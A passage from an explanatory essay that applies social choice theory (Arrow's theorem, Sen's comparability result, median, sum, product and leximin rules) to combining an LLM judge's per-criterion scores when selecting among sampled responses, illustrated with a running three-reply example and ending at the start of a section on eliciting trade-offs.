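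He therefore considers a ninth requirement, error-proofness. Suppose theory P ranks at least as high as theory Q overall, but Q has the higher grade on one criterion. Changing the grades on that criterion must not raise Q's overall grade or lower P's. No rule can guarantee this for every pair, but exactly one rule guarantees it for "polarised" pairs, where the higher one theory's grade on a criterion, the lower the other's. This rule is Majority Judgment, Balinski and Laraki's refinement of the median rule, which breaks ties using the grades on either side of the median.

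In Boyer-Kassem's example, an astronomer around 1600 grades two theories on three criteria. Ptolemy's gets good, good and fair, and Copernicus's gets very good, good and bad. Both medians are "good". Ptolemy's theory wins the tie-break because its grades are closer together, but doubling the weight of one criterion, simplicity, makes Copernicus's theory the winner.

In the mould example, reply A's scores add up to 21 and reply B's to 18. If the judge mistakenly gave B 10 for safety instead of 6, B's sum would rise to 22 and overtake A's, while B's median would stay at 6. But if B deserved the 10, its median would still be 6. Whether the median's resistance to unusual scores is an advantage depends on whether those scores are more often mistakes or warnings.

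### When the same grade means different things

The median rule compares grades across criteria, so a given grade must mean the same thing on each criterion. *Grading in Groups* (Morreau, 2016) gives an example where it doesn't. Jack and Jill each take two tests. A lenient teacher marks the first and gives a B for 60% or more. A strict teacher marks the second, requires 85% for a B, and gives a D for scores as high as 65%. Jack scores 63% and 88%, which earns him two Bs. Jill scores 89% and 64%, which earns her a B and a D. Jack has the better grades, but Jill has the higher average score, 76.5% against 75.5%.

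Morreau then considers the extreme case, in which the person combining the grades knows nothing about where each grader draws the lines. A B for Jack and a C for Jill then show only that this grader put Jack above Jill, because any other pair of grades in the same order could have come from the same underlying scores. Grades therefore lose their advantage over rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies again. Morreau proves that no grading rule that meets Arrow-style conditions can guarantee the same result as combining the graders' underlying estimates directly, whatever method satisfying independence is used to combine them.

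The problem comes more from not knowing the thresholds than from differences between them. If everyone knows that one teacher's B is another's C, they can allow for it. Morreau leaves open how much knowledge is enough between complete ignorance and complete knowledge. In *Supergrading*, Morreau (2020) even finds that diverse standards can be an advantage, because they can help a group of graders distinguish between more items. That result is about several people grading the same items, though, so it is less reassuring when the grades are for different qualities.

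In a score table, the same doubt applies to a 6 for safety and a 6 for completeness, even when one judge gives both. A rubric could define the levels by their consequences for the user, so that "acceptable" on any criterion means most users would have no reason to ask again. Morreau doubts that definitions in ordinary language are enough on their own, since phrases like "very good" are themselves elastic. Expert panels supplement them with worked examples, checklists and calibration exercises, and developers could do the same for LLM judges.

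### Why numerical scores may not be enough

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 (Theorem 8*2) that numerical scores, even ones with meaningful differences, don't avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless the criteria are comparable.

Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, explains comparability as a constraint on the rule. If score differences can be compared within each criterion but not between criteria, stretching or shifting each criterion's scores separately doesn't change the information they contain. The rule must therefore return the same ranking before and after.

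Adding the scores fails this test. A's sum is 21 and C's is 20. If we replace every completeness score $s$ with $s/4 + 6.75$, A's completeness stays at 9, but C's rises from 5 to 8. This keeps the order and the relative sizes of the gaps on that criterion, but C's sum is now 23 and C wins.

The same device gives a sketch of Sen's proof. Suppose P and Q score $p > q$ on some criterion, and take any other two numbers with $p' > q'$. Define

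$$\varphi(s) = as + b, \qquad a = \frac{p'-q'}{p-q}, \qquad b = p' - ap$$

Then $a$ is positive, $\varphi(p) = p'$ and $\varphi(q) = q'$. Stretching and shifting a column can thus turn any pair of unequal scores into any other pair in the same order, and if the scores are equal, a shift is enough. We can do this separately for each criterion, so we can give P and Q their scores from any other table that puts them in the same order on every criterion. The scores of the other responses change too, but by independence they don't affect how the rule ranks P and Q. The rule must therefore rank P and Q the same way in both tables. This means its ranking of the two depends only on their order on each criterion, and Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only this order.

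The argument fails if the exchange rate between criteria is fixed. If we can only multiply all three columns by the same factor, A's one-point lead over C on accuracy remains a quarter of its four-point lead on completeness. A then has the highest sum whatever the factor.

The argument also fails if the scores have a true zero. We can then multiply a column by a positive number but not shift it, so the ratio between two scores stays the same and we can't turn 9 and 5 into 9 and 8. Okasha points out that we can then compare percentage gains on one criterion with percentage losses on another, and he cites a proof by Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark that this is enough to avoid the impossibility.

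Scholars disagree about how often such comparisons are justified. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. In the debate about scientific theories, Jacob Stegenga argues that criteria such as simplicity and accuracy are rarely comparable. Okasha agrees that they often aren't comparable, but argues that Bayesian reasoning escapes the theorem. Its two criteria are a theory's initial probability and how probable the theory makes the evidence, and multiplying them gives a sensible ranking.

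Developers are arguably better placed than scientists to set trade-offs between criteria, because they can decide as a matter of policy how many points of completeness to give up for a point of safety, whereas scientists can't decide what makes a theory true. Such a policy can still be unwise, and it works only if the judge's scales stay stable. Treating an LLM judge's scores only as a ranking on each criterion avoids these assumptions, but it discards the information that makes it possible to avoid Arrow's impossibility result.

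### Fixed options and newly drawn responses

Another possible reply to the theorem is that it doesn't apply to criteria at all. Arrow kept the options fixed and let people's preferences vary, which suits elections because any voter might have ranked the candidates differently. Okasha gives the example of an elderly Labour supporter who could easily have moved to the right in middle age.

In selection, by contrast, the criteria are fixed and the responses are new each time. Response A is unsafe because of what it recommends, and a version that didn't recommend it would be a different response. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can't "change its mind" about the options. If so, it is unreasonable to require a rule to handle every combination of rankings, because most of them could never arise.

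Morreau makes the same argument about scientific theories. His simplified model has seven theories and two criteria, simplicity and fit to the data. The order by simplicity never changes, and the order by fit depends on which of 511 possible data sets is observed, so there are at most 511 combinations of rankings. An unrestricted domain would contain more than 2.2 billion. He concludes that Arrow's theorem does not limit the choice of theory in this model, and probably not in real science either.

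Okasha, who applied the theorem to science in 2011, concedes that some criteria are fixed in this way and that the unrestricted-domain condition is then inappropriate. But Arrow's proof needs much less variety than that condition allows, so the other conditions can still be incompatible on a smaller domain. He did not know whether this happens with one fixed criterion and one that can vary freely. Weymark gave him the partial answer that if neither criterion has ties, some rule meets the remaining conditions, but among any three theories, a single criterion decides the ranking of at least one pair.

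The case for fixed rankings is also weaker for judged responses than for theories, because a judge can score the same response differently from one run to the next. A developer who wants to know how these differences affect the choice needs a rule that works for many versions of the score table. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives this kind of sensitivity analysis as a reason for considering more than one set of rankings.

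In 1976 Parks, and independently Kemp and Ng, proved impossibility results that apply even to a single set of rankings. They replaced independence with neutrality, which requires the rule to treat two pairs of options alike if the pattern of rankings is the same for both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia rejects neutrality because it forces the rule to ignore relevant facts. Suppose we take money from one man and give it to another. Neutrality requires the same verdict whether we take from the rich to give to the poor or the reverse, because in both cases the loser objects and the winner approves.

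In ethics, a good objection to neutrality is that facts about the options can matter beyond how they are ranked. A rule that uses only each criterion's ranking of the responses has no such facts to draw on. Suppose the rule also treats the criteria equally, and three criteria rank responses X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Two criteria favor X over Y, two favor Y over Z, and two favor Z over X. Following the majority on every pair gives a cycle, and following the minority gives the same cycle in reverse, so the only consistent result is a three-way tie.

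### Treating "response 1" as a label

Selection software receives responses as numbered rows, and the text in each row changes from prompt to prompt. This suggests applying Arrow's theorem to the labels "response 1", "response 2" and "response 3" instead of to particular texts. Over many prompts, these labels could receive almost any combination of rankings across the criteria, so the unrestricted-domain condition looks reasonable again.

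The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* warn against treating the options as labels that stand for new texts each time, because this blurs the distinction between independence and a more demanding condition, strong neutrality. Independence requires consistency about one pair of options when the rankings of other options change. Strong neutrality also requires consistency between one pair and a different pair. Under the label reading, independence already covers different pairs, and so demands more than Arrow intended. Morreau wrote both the entry and the papers on one side of this dispute, but his opponent Okasha also thinks the label reading is likely to cause confusion.

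The objection is much weaker for a rule that uses only the score table. If three answers to a question about tax received the same nine scores as the mould replies, the rule would have to make the same choice, because its input would be identical. If the rule also ignores the order of the rows and compares two responses only by their own scores, it must treat any two pairs with the same scores alike, so strong neutrality adds no further requirement.

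Boyer-Kassem defends an unrestricted domain for similar practical reasons. Even if the grades are fixed in each case, people want a rule they can use to compare any theories, however many there are. Developers are in the same position when they choose a rule before seeing the tables.

Arrow's theorem still applies to rules that use only the order of the responses on each criterion and must handle every possible table of scores for three or more responses. Any such rule will do at least one of the following: produce cycles, let one criterion override the rest, fail to favour a response that is better on every criterion, or let the comparison of two responses depend on other responses. Morreau proved a version of the theorem in which the variety comes from different options instead of different rankings of the same options, and found that it applies to his simplified model of science.

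A rule that uses the prompt as well as the table has somewhat more freedom. It could give safety more weight for a question about cleaning chemicals than for a request for a poem. But a single prompt produces a different table each time the developer samples from the model, so the same problem arises within each prompt.

### Tables that never produce a cycle

The remaining possibility is that tables as awkward as X, Y and Z don't turn up in practice. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Beyond Arrow* for benchmarks that rank language models on several metrics. One of their main examples is HELM MMLU, which tests models in 57 subjects and records their accuracy, speed and output length.

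Cycles appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. Because the search went through sets of three metrics, the result shows that most subjects contain at least one cycle, but not that most comparisons produce one.

Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but adding a model can then change the order of the others. On world history questions, adding Llama-2 to a list of 15 more accurate models dropped Claude-3-Opus from third to fifth overall, behind GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude-3-Opus lost a place on speed and GPT-3.5 did not. Similar reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

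Gordienko and colleagues argue that assuming an unrestricted domain is nevertheless unreasonable for benchmarks, because metrics are related in systematic ways. They identify three restrictions on the rankings under which following the majority of metrics always gives a consistent order. One is single-peakedness, which holds if we can arrange the options in a line so that, on each criterion, they rank steadily lower as we move away from the best one in either direction.

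Suppose three responses differ mainly in length. The shortest is best for brevity, the longest for completeness, and the middle one for clarity. Each criterion acts as a voter whose ranking is single-peaked, meaning that responses rank lower as their length moves away from that of the top-ranked response in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked rankings, majority voting produces no cycles and the median voter's favourite wins. Here that is the medium-length response. With an even number of criteria this is not guaranteed, but adding a fixed extra ranking that is also single-peaked by length restores the guarantee.

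With three responses and no ties, single-peakedness means that at least one response never comes last. The mould replies are not single-peaked, since B is last on accuracy, C on completeness and A on safety. They do satisfy another of the restrictions, group separability. This usually means that any set of options can be split into two groups so that, on each criterion, everything in one group ranks above everything in the other. A can be separated from B and C because it ranks above both on accuracy and completeness and below both on safety. X, Y and Z satisfy neither restriction, because each comes first once, second once and last once.

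In HELM MMLU, about 41% of the tested combinations of models and metrics (1,426 of 3,486) had single-peaked rankings in all 57 subjects. We can't use this figure to estimate how often sampled responses would have single-peaked rankings, because it comes from a fixed list of models and metrics, and the metrics include speed and output length. Developers could run the same check on score tables from past prompts, but they would still need a fallback for new tables that fail it. A rule that goes by the majority of criteria also ignores the size of every lead. For the mould replies, it gives a consistent order with A at the top.

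## Which ways of combining scores fit which kinds of scale

A developer who wants to use more than the order of the scores can combine them by taking their sum, product, minimum or median. Which of these makes sense depends on what the scores mean. As with Sen's theorem, the developer can test a rule by converting the scores to a different scale that carries the same information. If the rule then selects a different response, its original selection depended on an arbitrary feature of the scale.

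Economists worked out this test for rules that combine the welfare of different people. d’Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, survey that work and note that the same mathematics can describe a decision with several objectives. Here is what each rule selects after some changes of scale:

| Change of scale | Sum | Product | Lowest score | Median |
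|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | C | B | A |
| Multiply the safety scores by 10 | C | C | A | A |
| Add 10 to the safety scores | A | A | A | A |
| Subtract 5 from the completeness scores | A | A | A | C |
| Replace every score with its logarithm | C | C | B | A |

A rule passes the test for a given kind of change only if that change can't alter its choice in any score table, because an unchanged choice in one table can be a coincidence. For example, the median still selects A after either change to the safety scores, but not after the change to completeness.

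The theorems below concern rules that rank the responses in every table and compare any two of them only by their own scores. The theorems differ mainly in which changes of scale must not affect the ranking.

### The sum

The combined score of response $i$ is

$$S_i = \sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}$$

The average leads to the same choice, because it is the sum divided by the number of criteria.

Choosing the response with the highest sum requires a point to be worth the same on every criterion. Only the differences between responses affect the choice, so a 6 for safety need not be as good as a 6 for completeness. Moving from C to A gains one point of accuracy and four of completeness and loses four of safety, for a net gain of one. Adding 10 to every safety score raises the sums from 21, 18 and 20 to 31, 28 and 30, and A still has the highest. A developer can add a different constant to each criterion's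 scores, or multiply all the scores by the same positive number, without changing the choice.

Multiplying the scores on only one criterion, however, can change which response wins. If the safety scores are multiplied by 10, the sums for A, B and C are 48, 72 and 83, so C wins. C overtakes A once the factor exceeds 1.25, so A is the right choice only if a point of safety is worth no more than 1.25 points on the other criteria.

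Comparing responses by their summed scores requires knowing how large the gaps between scores are, not just which gaps are larger. In an example adapted from d'Aspremont and Gevers, one response scores 4, 4 and 4, and another scores 1, 2 and 8.5. The first has the higher sum, 12 against 11.5. If the judge had given 10 instead of 8.5, the order of the scores and the order of the gaps between them would stay the same, but the second response would win with 13.

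A rule must rank responses by the sum of their scores if it treats the criteria alike, ranks one response above another whenever the first scores higher on every criterion, and keeps the same ranking when a constant is added to all the scores on any one criterion. d'Aspremont and Gevers give a short proof, which they first applied to this problem in 1977 and which goes back to a 1954 argument by John Milnor.

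Response B has scores of 6, 6 and 6, and an invented response has 9, 6 and 3, so their sums are equal. Because the rule treats the criteria alike, we can sort each row from lowest to highest, which gives (6, 6, 6) and (3, 6, 9). In each position, we then subtract the smaller of the two scores from both, which leaves (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3). This shifts each position separately, so it can't change how the rows compare. Sorting again gives (0, 0, 3) twice, so the two responses tie. The same steps reduce any two rows with equal sums to zeros in at most $k$ rounds.

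If the sums differ, we can lower every score of the response with the higher sum by the same amount until the sums match. A's sum is one point higher than C's, so we subtract a third of a point from each of A's three scores. By the first part of the proof, this lowered version of A ties with C. A scores higher than the lowered version on every criterion, so A ranks above C.

The most questionable condition is that the rule treats the criteria alike, so that swapping a response's accuracy and safety scores would make no difference. Many developers would reject this. Without this condition, a rule whose rankings stay the same when a different constant is added to each criterion's scores must be a weighted sum, provided that it is continuous (tiny changes in the scores never reverse a clear preference) and counts an improvement on any criterion in a response's favor.

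The sum ranks responses by total points, however unevenly those points are spread across the criteria. B has the most even scores of the three replies, but it can't be the sole winner of any weighted sum. A mixture of one part A and three parts C would score 8.25, 6 and 6, which is at least as good as B on every criterion, so A or C does at least as well as B whatever the weights.

### The product

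Here the combined score is

$$P_i = \prod_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}$$

Ranking responses by the product of their scores depends on percentage changes. Moving from A to C lowers accuracy by 11% and completeness by 44% but raises safety by 133%, so the product rises from 243 to 280. The product for B is 216. Multiplying every safety score by 10 multiplies all three products by 10, so C still wins. The developer can multiply each criterion by a different positive number without changing the ranking, and so doesn't need to know how much a point of safety is worth in points of accuracy.

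However, the product requires scales with a true zero. Adding 10 to the safety scores turns A's 3 into 13 and C's 7 into 17, which shrinks C's lead on safety from 133% to 31%. A then beats C by 1,053 to 680.

Few criteria have the non-arbitrary zero that a ratio scale needs. Nebel's *Extensive measurement in social choice* describes the standard way to construct such a scale, which is to compare objects whose measures add up when we join them, like rods laid end to end. A completeness score that counts required points works like this, but it is hard to see what joining two amounts of clarity would mean.

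*Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Weymark and Tsui, 1997) proves that a continuous rule for combining positive scores must be a weighted product, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, if it meets two conditions. Multiplying each criterion's scores by a different positive constant must not change the ranking, and raising any one score while the others stay the same must count as an improvement. If the rule also treats the criteria alike, the weights are equal and the rule is the plain product.

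d'Aspremont and Gevers derive this from the result for sums by taking logarithms. Since $\log(bs) = \log b + \log s$, multiplying a criterion by $b$ adds the constant $\log b$ to the logarithm of each of its scores. A rule that ignores separate multiplications of the scores therefore ignores separate shifts of their logarithms, so it must add the logarithms up. And because

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log s_{ij} = \log \prod_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}$$

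the response with the highest sum of logarithms also has the highest product. If the rule gives the criteria different weights, the weights on the logarithms become exponents on the scores.

The restriction to positive scores matters because the judge's scale for the mould replies starts at 0. A response with scores of 9, 9 and 0 and one with 1, 1 and 0 both have a product of 0, so the rule ranks them equally. Weymark and Tsui proved that once zeros are allowed, a continuous rule whose rankings don't change when each criterion's scores are multiplied by a different positive constant can't also count every improvement. If negative scores are allowed too, a single criterion must determine the ranking, even if the rule only has to count improvements on all criteria at once.

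Developers should therefore not multiply raw reward-model scores, which have no fixed zero and can be negative. A response with rewards of −2, −3 and 1 would get a product of 6, the same as one with rewards of 2, 3 and 1.

When scores are suitable for multiplication, the product favours balanced responses more than the sum does. Losing one point reduces the product by a third when the score is 3, but only by a ninth when the score is 9. C benefits because its lowest score is 5. B is even more balanced, but its total is too low.

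### The lowest score

A developer who cares most about a response's worst fault can use

$$L_i = \min_{j} s_{ij}$$

and select B, whose lowest score is 6, against 3 for A and 5 for C. If two responses have the same lowest score, the developer compares their second-lowest scores, then their third-lowest, and so on. Economists call this version leximin. The tie-break is more than a detail. Without it, a response with scores of 9, 9 and 3 would tie with one that scored 4, 4 and 3, although the first dominates the second.

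This rule assumes that levels are comparable across criteria, so that a 5 for completeness is a worse result than a 6 for safety. It doesn't use the sizes of the gaps between levels. A developer can therefore square every score, take logarithms, or relabel the levels in any other way that preserves their order without changing the choice, as long as the relabelling is the same for every criterion. Changing one criterion alone can alter the choice. If the developer adds 10 to the safety scores only, safety is no longer the weakest point of any reply, and A wins with a lowest score of 9.

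The sum and leximin seem to express opposite values, but they come from nearly the same conditions. d'Aspremont and Gevers describe a theorem that Deschamps and Gevers published in the late 1970s for cases with at least three criteria. It assumes that both levels and differences are comparable, and adds these conditions:

- An improvement on any criterion counts.
- For any two criteria, some gain on one exactly offsets some loss on the other.
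- Criteria on which two responses have the same score don't affect how those responses compare, a condition called separability.

Only three kinds of rule remain: a weighted sum, with tie-breaking left open; leximin, which compares the lowest scores first; and leximax, which compares the highest scores first. If levels are not comparable across criteria, adding a different constant to each criterion's scores must not change the ranking, and only the weighted sum meets this requirement. If levels are comparable but differences are not, applying the same order-preserving transformation to every criterion's scores must not change the ranking. This requirement rules out the weighted sum, and a weak condition favouring evenness then rules out leximax, leaving only leximin.

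So a developer who accepts the other conditions can't choose between the sum and leximin purely by deciding how much to care about weak points, because the information in the scores may already determine the choice. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, similarly concludes that even when levels and differences of people's welfare are both comparable, the available rules must leave out a range of questions about how welfare is distributed.

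Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, gives a separate argument for leximin that starts from conflicts between two people. It assumes that welfare levels are comparable and that the rule is equitable whenever only two people are affected. If the rule also satisfies independence and works for all possible welfare levels, it must be equitable, in the same sense, however many people are affected. Accepting a principle that seems harmless when two responses differ on only two criteria can therefore commit a developer to applying it when they differ on many.

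With ten criteria, for instance, leximin prefers a response that scores 6 on all of them to one that scores 10 on nine and 5 on the other. In the mould example, B would still beat C if C's accuracy and safety both rose to 10, because C's completeness would still be 5. d'Aspremont and Gevers report the standard criticism that leximin lets the slightest gain for the worst-off outweigh any loss to everyone else. This is especially concerning with LLM judges, because a small error in one score can decide the result.

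### The median

The median is the middle score when a response's scores are in order:

$$M_i = \operatorname{median}(s_{i1}, \dots, s_{ik})$$

Like the lowest score, it requires comparable levels and is unaffected by any common relabelling that preserves their order, so it suits verbal grades. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) mentions health surveys with the answers "excellent", "very good", "good", "fair" and "poor". Researchers usually code these as 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, but coding "excellent" as 10 would be equally valid, because only the order has meaning.

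Suppose a judge using these grades gives one response "excellent", "fair" and "fair", and another "very good", "good" and "good". With the usual coding, the second response has the higher sum, 10 to 9. If "excellent" is coded as 10 instead, the first has the higher sum, 14 to 10. Under either coding, the median is "fair" for the first response and "good" for the second.

The median can pick a different winner, though, if the scores on one criterion are changed separately from the others. Subtracting 5 from the completeness scores lowers A's median from 9 to 4, while B's stays at 6 and C's at 7, so C wins. With an even number of criteria, there are two middle scores. Averaging them would assume that the sizes of the differences between scores are meaningful, so a developer who trusts only the order of the scores has to decide in advance whether to use the lower or the higher one.

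The median ignores the same changes of scale as leximin, but the theorem on leximin doesn't lead to it, partly because the median violates separability. Suppose one response scores 9 for accuracy and 2 for completeness, another scores 6 for both, and the two have the same safety score. If that score is 0, the medians are 2 and 6, and the second response wins. If it is 10, the medians are 9 and 6, and the first wins. It is odd that the safety score decides the winner when both responses have the same one.

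The median stands out for its resistance to errors, which led Boyer-Kassem to Majority Judgment. Majority Judgment's tie-break is needed here as well, because a response with scores of 9, 9 and 8 has the same median as A. Choosing by the median alone could therefore return A even though the other response dominates it.

The median favours responses that do well on more than half of the criteria, so it suits a long list of minor, noisily scored criteria better than a short list where one failure could hurt somebody.

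### Compromises between the rules

The sum, the product and the lowest score are all members of one family, or limits of it. For positive scores, choose a number $\beta$ and rank the responses by

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}^{\,\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the sum. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the ranking becomes that of the product, and as $\beta$ falls towards minus infinity, it becomes ranking by the lowest score. Among the mould replies, A wins when $\beta$ is 1 or 0.5, C wins from 0 down to −4, and B wins from −5 downwards.

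In *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation*, a survey of more than forty theorems, Chebotarev and Shamis (1997) credit Kevin Roberts with showing in 1980 when this family is the right one. The scores must have a true zero and a common unit, so the only rescaling that must not affect the choice is multiplying the scores on all criteria by the same positive number. Adding separability then leads to this family, with a weight on each criterion if the developer wants one. Morreau and Weymark call rules of this kind the Atkinson class and say they require comparable ratios, which means a developer has to be able to claim that a safety score of 6 is twice as good as a completeness score of 3.

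Scores without a true zero allow a different compromise, as long as levels and differences are both comparable. Sort each response's scores from lowest to highest, then give more weight to the lower ones. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the combined scores are 36 for A, 36 for B and 37 for C:

$$3 \times 5 + 2 \times 7 + 1 \times 8 = 37$$

Equal weights turn this rule into the sum, and weights of 1, 0 and 0 turn it into the lowest score. The weights belong to positions in the order, so the same weight can fall on safety for one response and on completeness for another. d'Aspremont and Gevers call this the generalised Gini family. A theorem in their survey derives it from comparable levels and differences, equal treatment of the criteria, continuity, a requirement that every improvement counts, and a principle that favours evening out scores without changing their total. The theorem also requires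 a limited form of separability, which applies only when the scores of both responses are in sorted order.

Both families let the developer decide how much weak points should matter, which is useful, but the scores can't determine $\beta$ or the weights.

### Real changes and changes of scale

The change-of-scale test has a weakness that matters when a rubric is carefully written. Morreau and Weymark point out that the standard theory uses only the numbers, so it can't distinguish a real change in quality from a change in how the judge writes it down.

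In their example, option $x$ gives two people welfare of 40 and 70, and option $y$ gives them 50 and 50. Somebody might reasonably prefer $x$ for its higher sum but give priority to the worst-off person whenever anyone falls below a certain threshold. If everyone's welfare really halved, to 20 and 35 under $x$ and 25 and 25 under $y$, the worst-off person would get priority and $y$ would be better. If the unit of measurement were then halved too, the numbers would return to 40 and 70 and to 50 and 50, but $y$ would still be better because nobody's welfare would have recovered. A rule that uses only the numbers can't distinguish this case from the first, so it would have to choose $x$ again.

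Morreau and Weymark's solution is to make the scale an input to the rule. They still require the rule to ignore changes in the scale alone, but it may respond to real changes in any way the designer likes. In response selection, the rubric serves as the scale. If it defines a safety score below 4 as "could injure the user", the rule can treat 4 as a threshold, even though no theorem based on the numbers alone would allow it. The developer must then tie the rule to that version of the rubric and convert any threshold when the rubric or the judge changes.

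### Matching the rule to the scores

The table below shows which rules a developer can defend, given what the scores mean. The weighted sum and product need the same kind of information as the unweighted versions, except that the weights express the exchange rate between criteria.

| What the scores mean | Changes of scale that lose no information | Defensible rules |
|---|---|---|
| Only the order on each criterion | Any order-preserving relabelling, separately for each criterion | Eliminate dominated responses; Borda count |
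| Differences on each criterion, with no exchange rate between criteria | Separate shifts and separate multiplications | Product of gains over a fixed reference response; sum after normalisation over the sample |
| Differences that are comparable across criteria | Separate shifts, common multiplication | Sum |
| Levels that are comparable across criteria | Common order-preserving relabelling | Lowest score with tie-break; median with tie-break |
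| Comparable levels and comparable differences | Common shift and multiplication | Any of the sum, lowest score and median; sum with more weight on lower scores |
| A true zero on each criterion, with all scores positive | Separate multiplications | Product |
| A true zero and a common unit, with all scores positive | Common multiplication | All of the rules in this section, including the family with $\beta$ |

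More informative scores permit more rules, so the developer has the most rules to choose from in the last row. In the first row, almost the only rules available are those that depend on the other responses.

LLM judges' scores are hard to place in the table. Their order on each criterion is the most reliable information they give, which suggests the first row, though a shared rubric with well-defined levels might justify the fourth. Many developers average the scores, which assumes the third row, without checking that it applies. Averaging may still be sensible, but it should be based on a decision about how much a point on each criterion should count.

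### When scores on different criteria can't be compared

If each criterion has its own reward model and there is no way to convert between the models' units, Sen's theorem implies that no satisfactory rule can rank responses by their own scores alone. The developer has to add information about how the criteria compare, or let the choice between two responses depend on other responses as well.

One way to add information is to define shared anchors. If differences are meaningful within each criterion, two anchors are enough to put every criterion on a common scale, just as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. For each criterion, the developer finds the score of a reply that is as bad as any reply could be, $l_j$, and of one that needs no improvement, $h_j$, and computes

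$$s'_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij} - l_j}{h_j - l_j}$$

Suppose these anchors are 0 and 10 for accuracy and completeness, but 2 and 7 for safety because the judge never gives a safety score outside that range. The safety scores of 3, 6 and 7 become 0.2, 0.8 and 1. The sums are 2.0 for A, 2.0 for B and 2.3 for C, so C wins. The formula is the same as for normalisation over the sample, but the anchors don't depend on which responses the model produced. The anchors must also match in meaning. If "as bad as possible" means an injury for safety and a dull sentence for clarity, the formula gives both a 0, and the scores are no more comparable than before.

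If only the order of the scores is meaningful, the rubric has to define every level in terms that apply to all the criteria. Two anchors aren't enough, because they don't determine the levels between them.

Another way is to ask people directly about trade-offs, such as how much completeness they would give up for one more point of safety. Their answers can be rough, because which of A and C has the higher sum depends only on whether a safety point is worth more or less than 1.25 points on the other criteria.

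People will disagree about such questions. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, asks how to merge conflicting comparisons into one. If the comparisons involve ratios, mild conditions lead to a Cobb-Douglas form, in effect a weighted geometric mean. For example, if one expert thinks a safety point is worth one point of completeness and another thinks it is worth four, the merged value with equal weights would be two. If the comparisons cover only levels and differences, the same conditions require one person's view to prevail. So it seems wise to ask for trade-offs as ratios.

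A developer who can't get such answers can compare every response with a fixed reference response. This is the idea behind John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which multiplies each party's gain over what they would have without an agreement. With reference scores of $r_j$, the combined score is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k} (s_{ij} - r_j)$$

Subtracting the reference's scores removes the arbitrary zero, and multiplying the gains makes the units irrelevant. The rule works only for responses that beat the reference on every criterion, so a refusal would be a bad reference because it is hard to beat on safety. A poor but harmless-looking reply is better, though its exact scores can change which response wins. If the reference scores 2 on every criterion, the products are 49 for A, 64 for B and 90 for C, so C wins. If it scores 4, 4 and 2, the products are 25, 16 and 20, so A wins.

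The remaining option is to use the sampled responses themselves to set the scale, through normalisation over the sample or a Borda count. d'Aspremont and Gevers accept that giving up independence allows such comparisons, but doubt that they are suitable for judging which outcome is better. They criticise the Borda count with an example about sharing a cake, which can be adapted to criteria. Suppose stronger chemicals make the mould replies more accurate and more complete, but less safe. The replies rank in order of strength on two criteria and in reverse order on the third, so the Borda count always selects the reply with the strongest chemicals, however dangerous they are.

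## Setting weights, minimum scores and vetoes

A developer who decides to add the scores still has to choose how much each criterion counts. In a weighted sum, the combined score of response $i$ is

$$S_i = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j s_{ij}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight on criterion $j$. Only the ratios between weights matter. If safety has a weight of 0.5 and completeness 0.25, one point of safety makes up for two points of completeness.

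### Weights as exchange rates

A weight is therefore an exchange rate between points, though people often treat it as a measure of how important a criterion is in general. For example, the prompt-testing tool Promptfoo has a feature called *Max Score* that selects the output with the highest weighted average. The feature's documentation gives a correctness check a weight of 3 and describes correctness as "3x more important".

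Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, argues that questions about relative importance are meaningless, even though people can answer them. Asking whether money or lives matter more has no useful answer unless the question specifies amounts, such as how much to pay for a safety feature that would save a given number of lives. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, likewise defines a trade-off as the gain on one objective that compensates for achieving less on another.

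The UK government's guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) gives the example of a family choosing a car. Safety is very important to them, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, it should have little influence on the choice. The guide rescales every criterion so that the worst option scores 0 and the best 100, which would turn a trivial difference in safety into 100 points. The weight on safety must therefore be low to compensate. Parnell and Trainor (2009) report that many analysts overlook this and set weights by importance alone.

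A rubric with fixed levels avoids part of the difficulty. If a safety point means the same thing on every prompt, the weight on safety can stay the same too, because a small difference in safety produces only a small difference in points.

How much a criterion counts also depends on how the judge scores it. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied scores computed from a judge's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" to each rubric question. For each criterion, they measured the gap between the average score of responses that satisfied it and the average score of those that didn't. A criterion with weight $w$ and gap $\Delta$ has an effective weight of $w\Delta$, so equal weights favour the criteria with the largest gaps.

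Fan and colleagues found that equalising the gaps made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly on one dataset fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though they used the true labels to make the adjustment. This was partly because dividing by a small gap also magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion. Limiting how far any one criterion could separate two responses worked better. However, they defined the correct ranking by the number of criteria each response satisfied, so the results don't show what to do when some criteria should count for more.

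### Asking people for trade-offs

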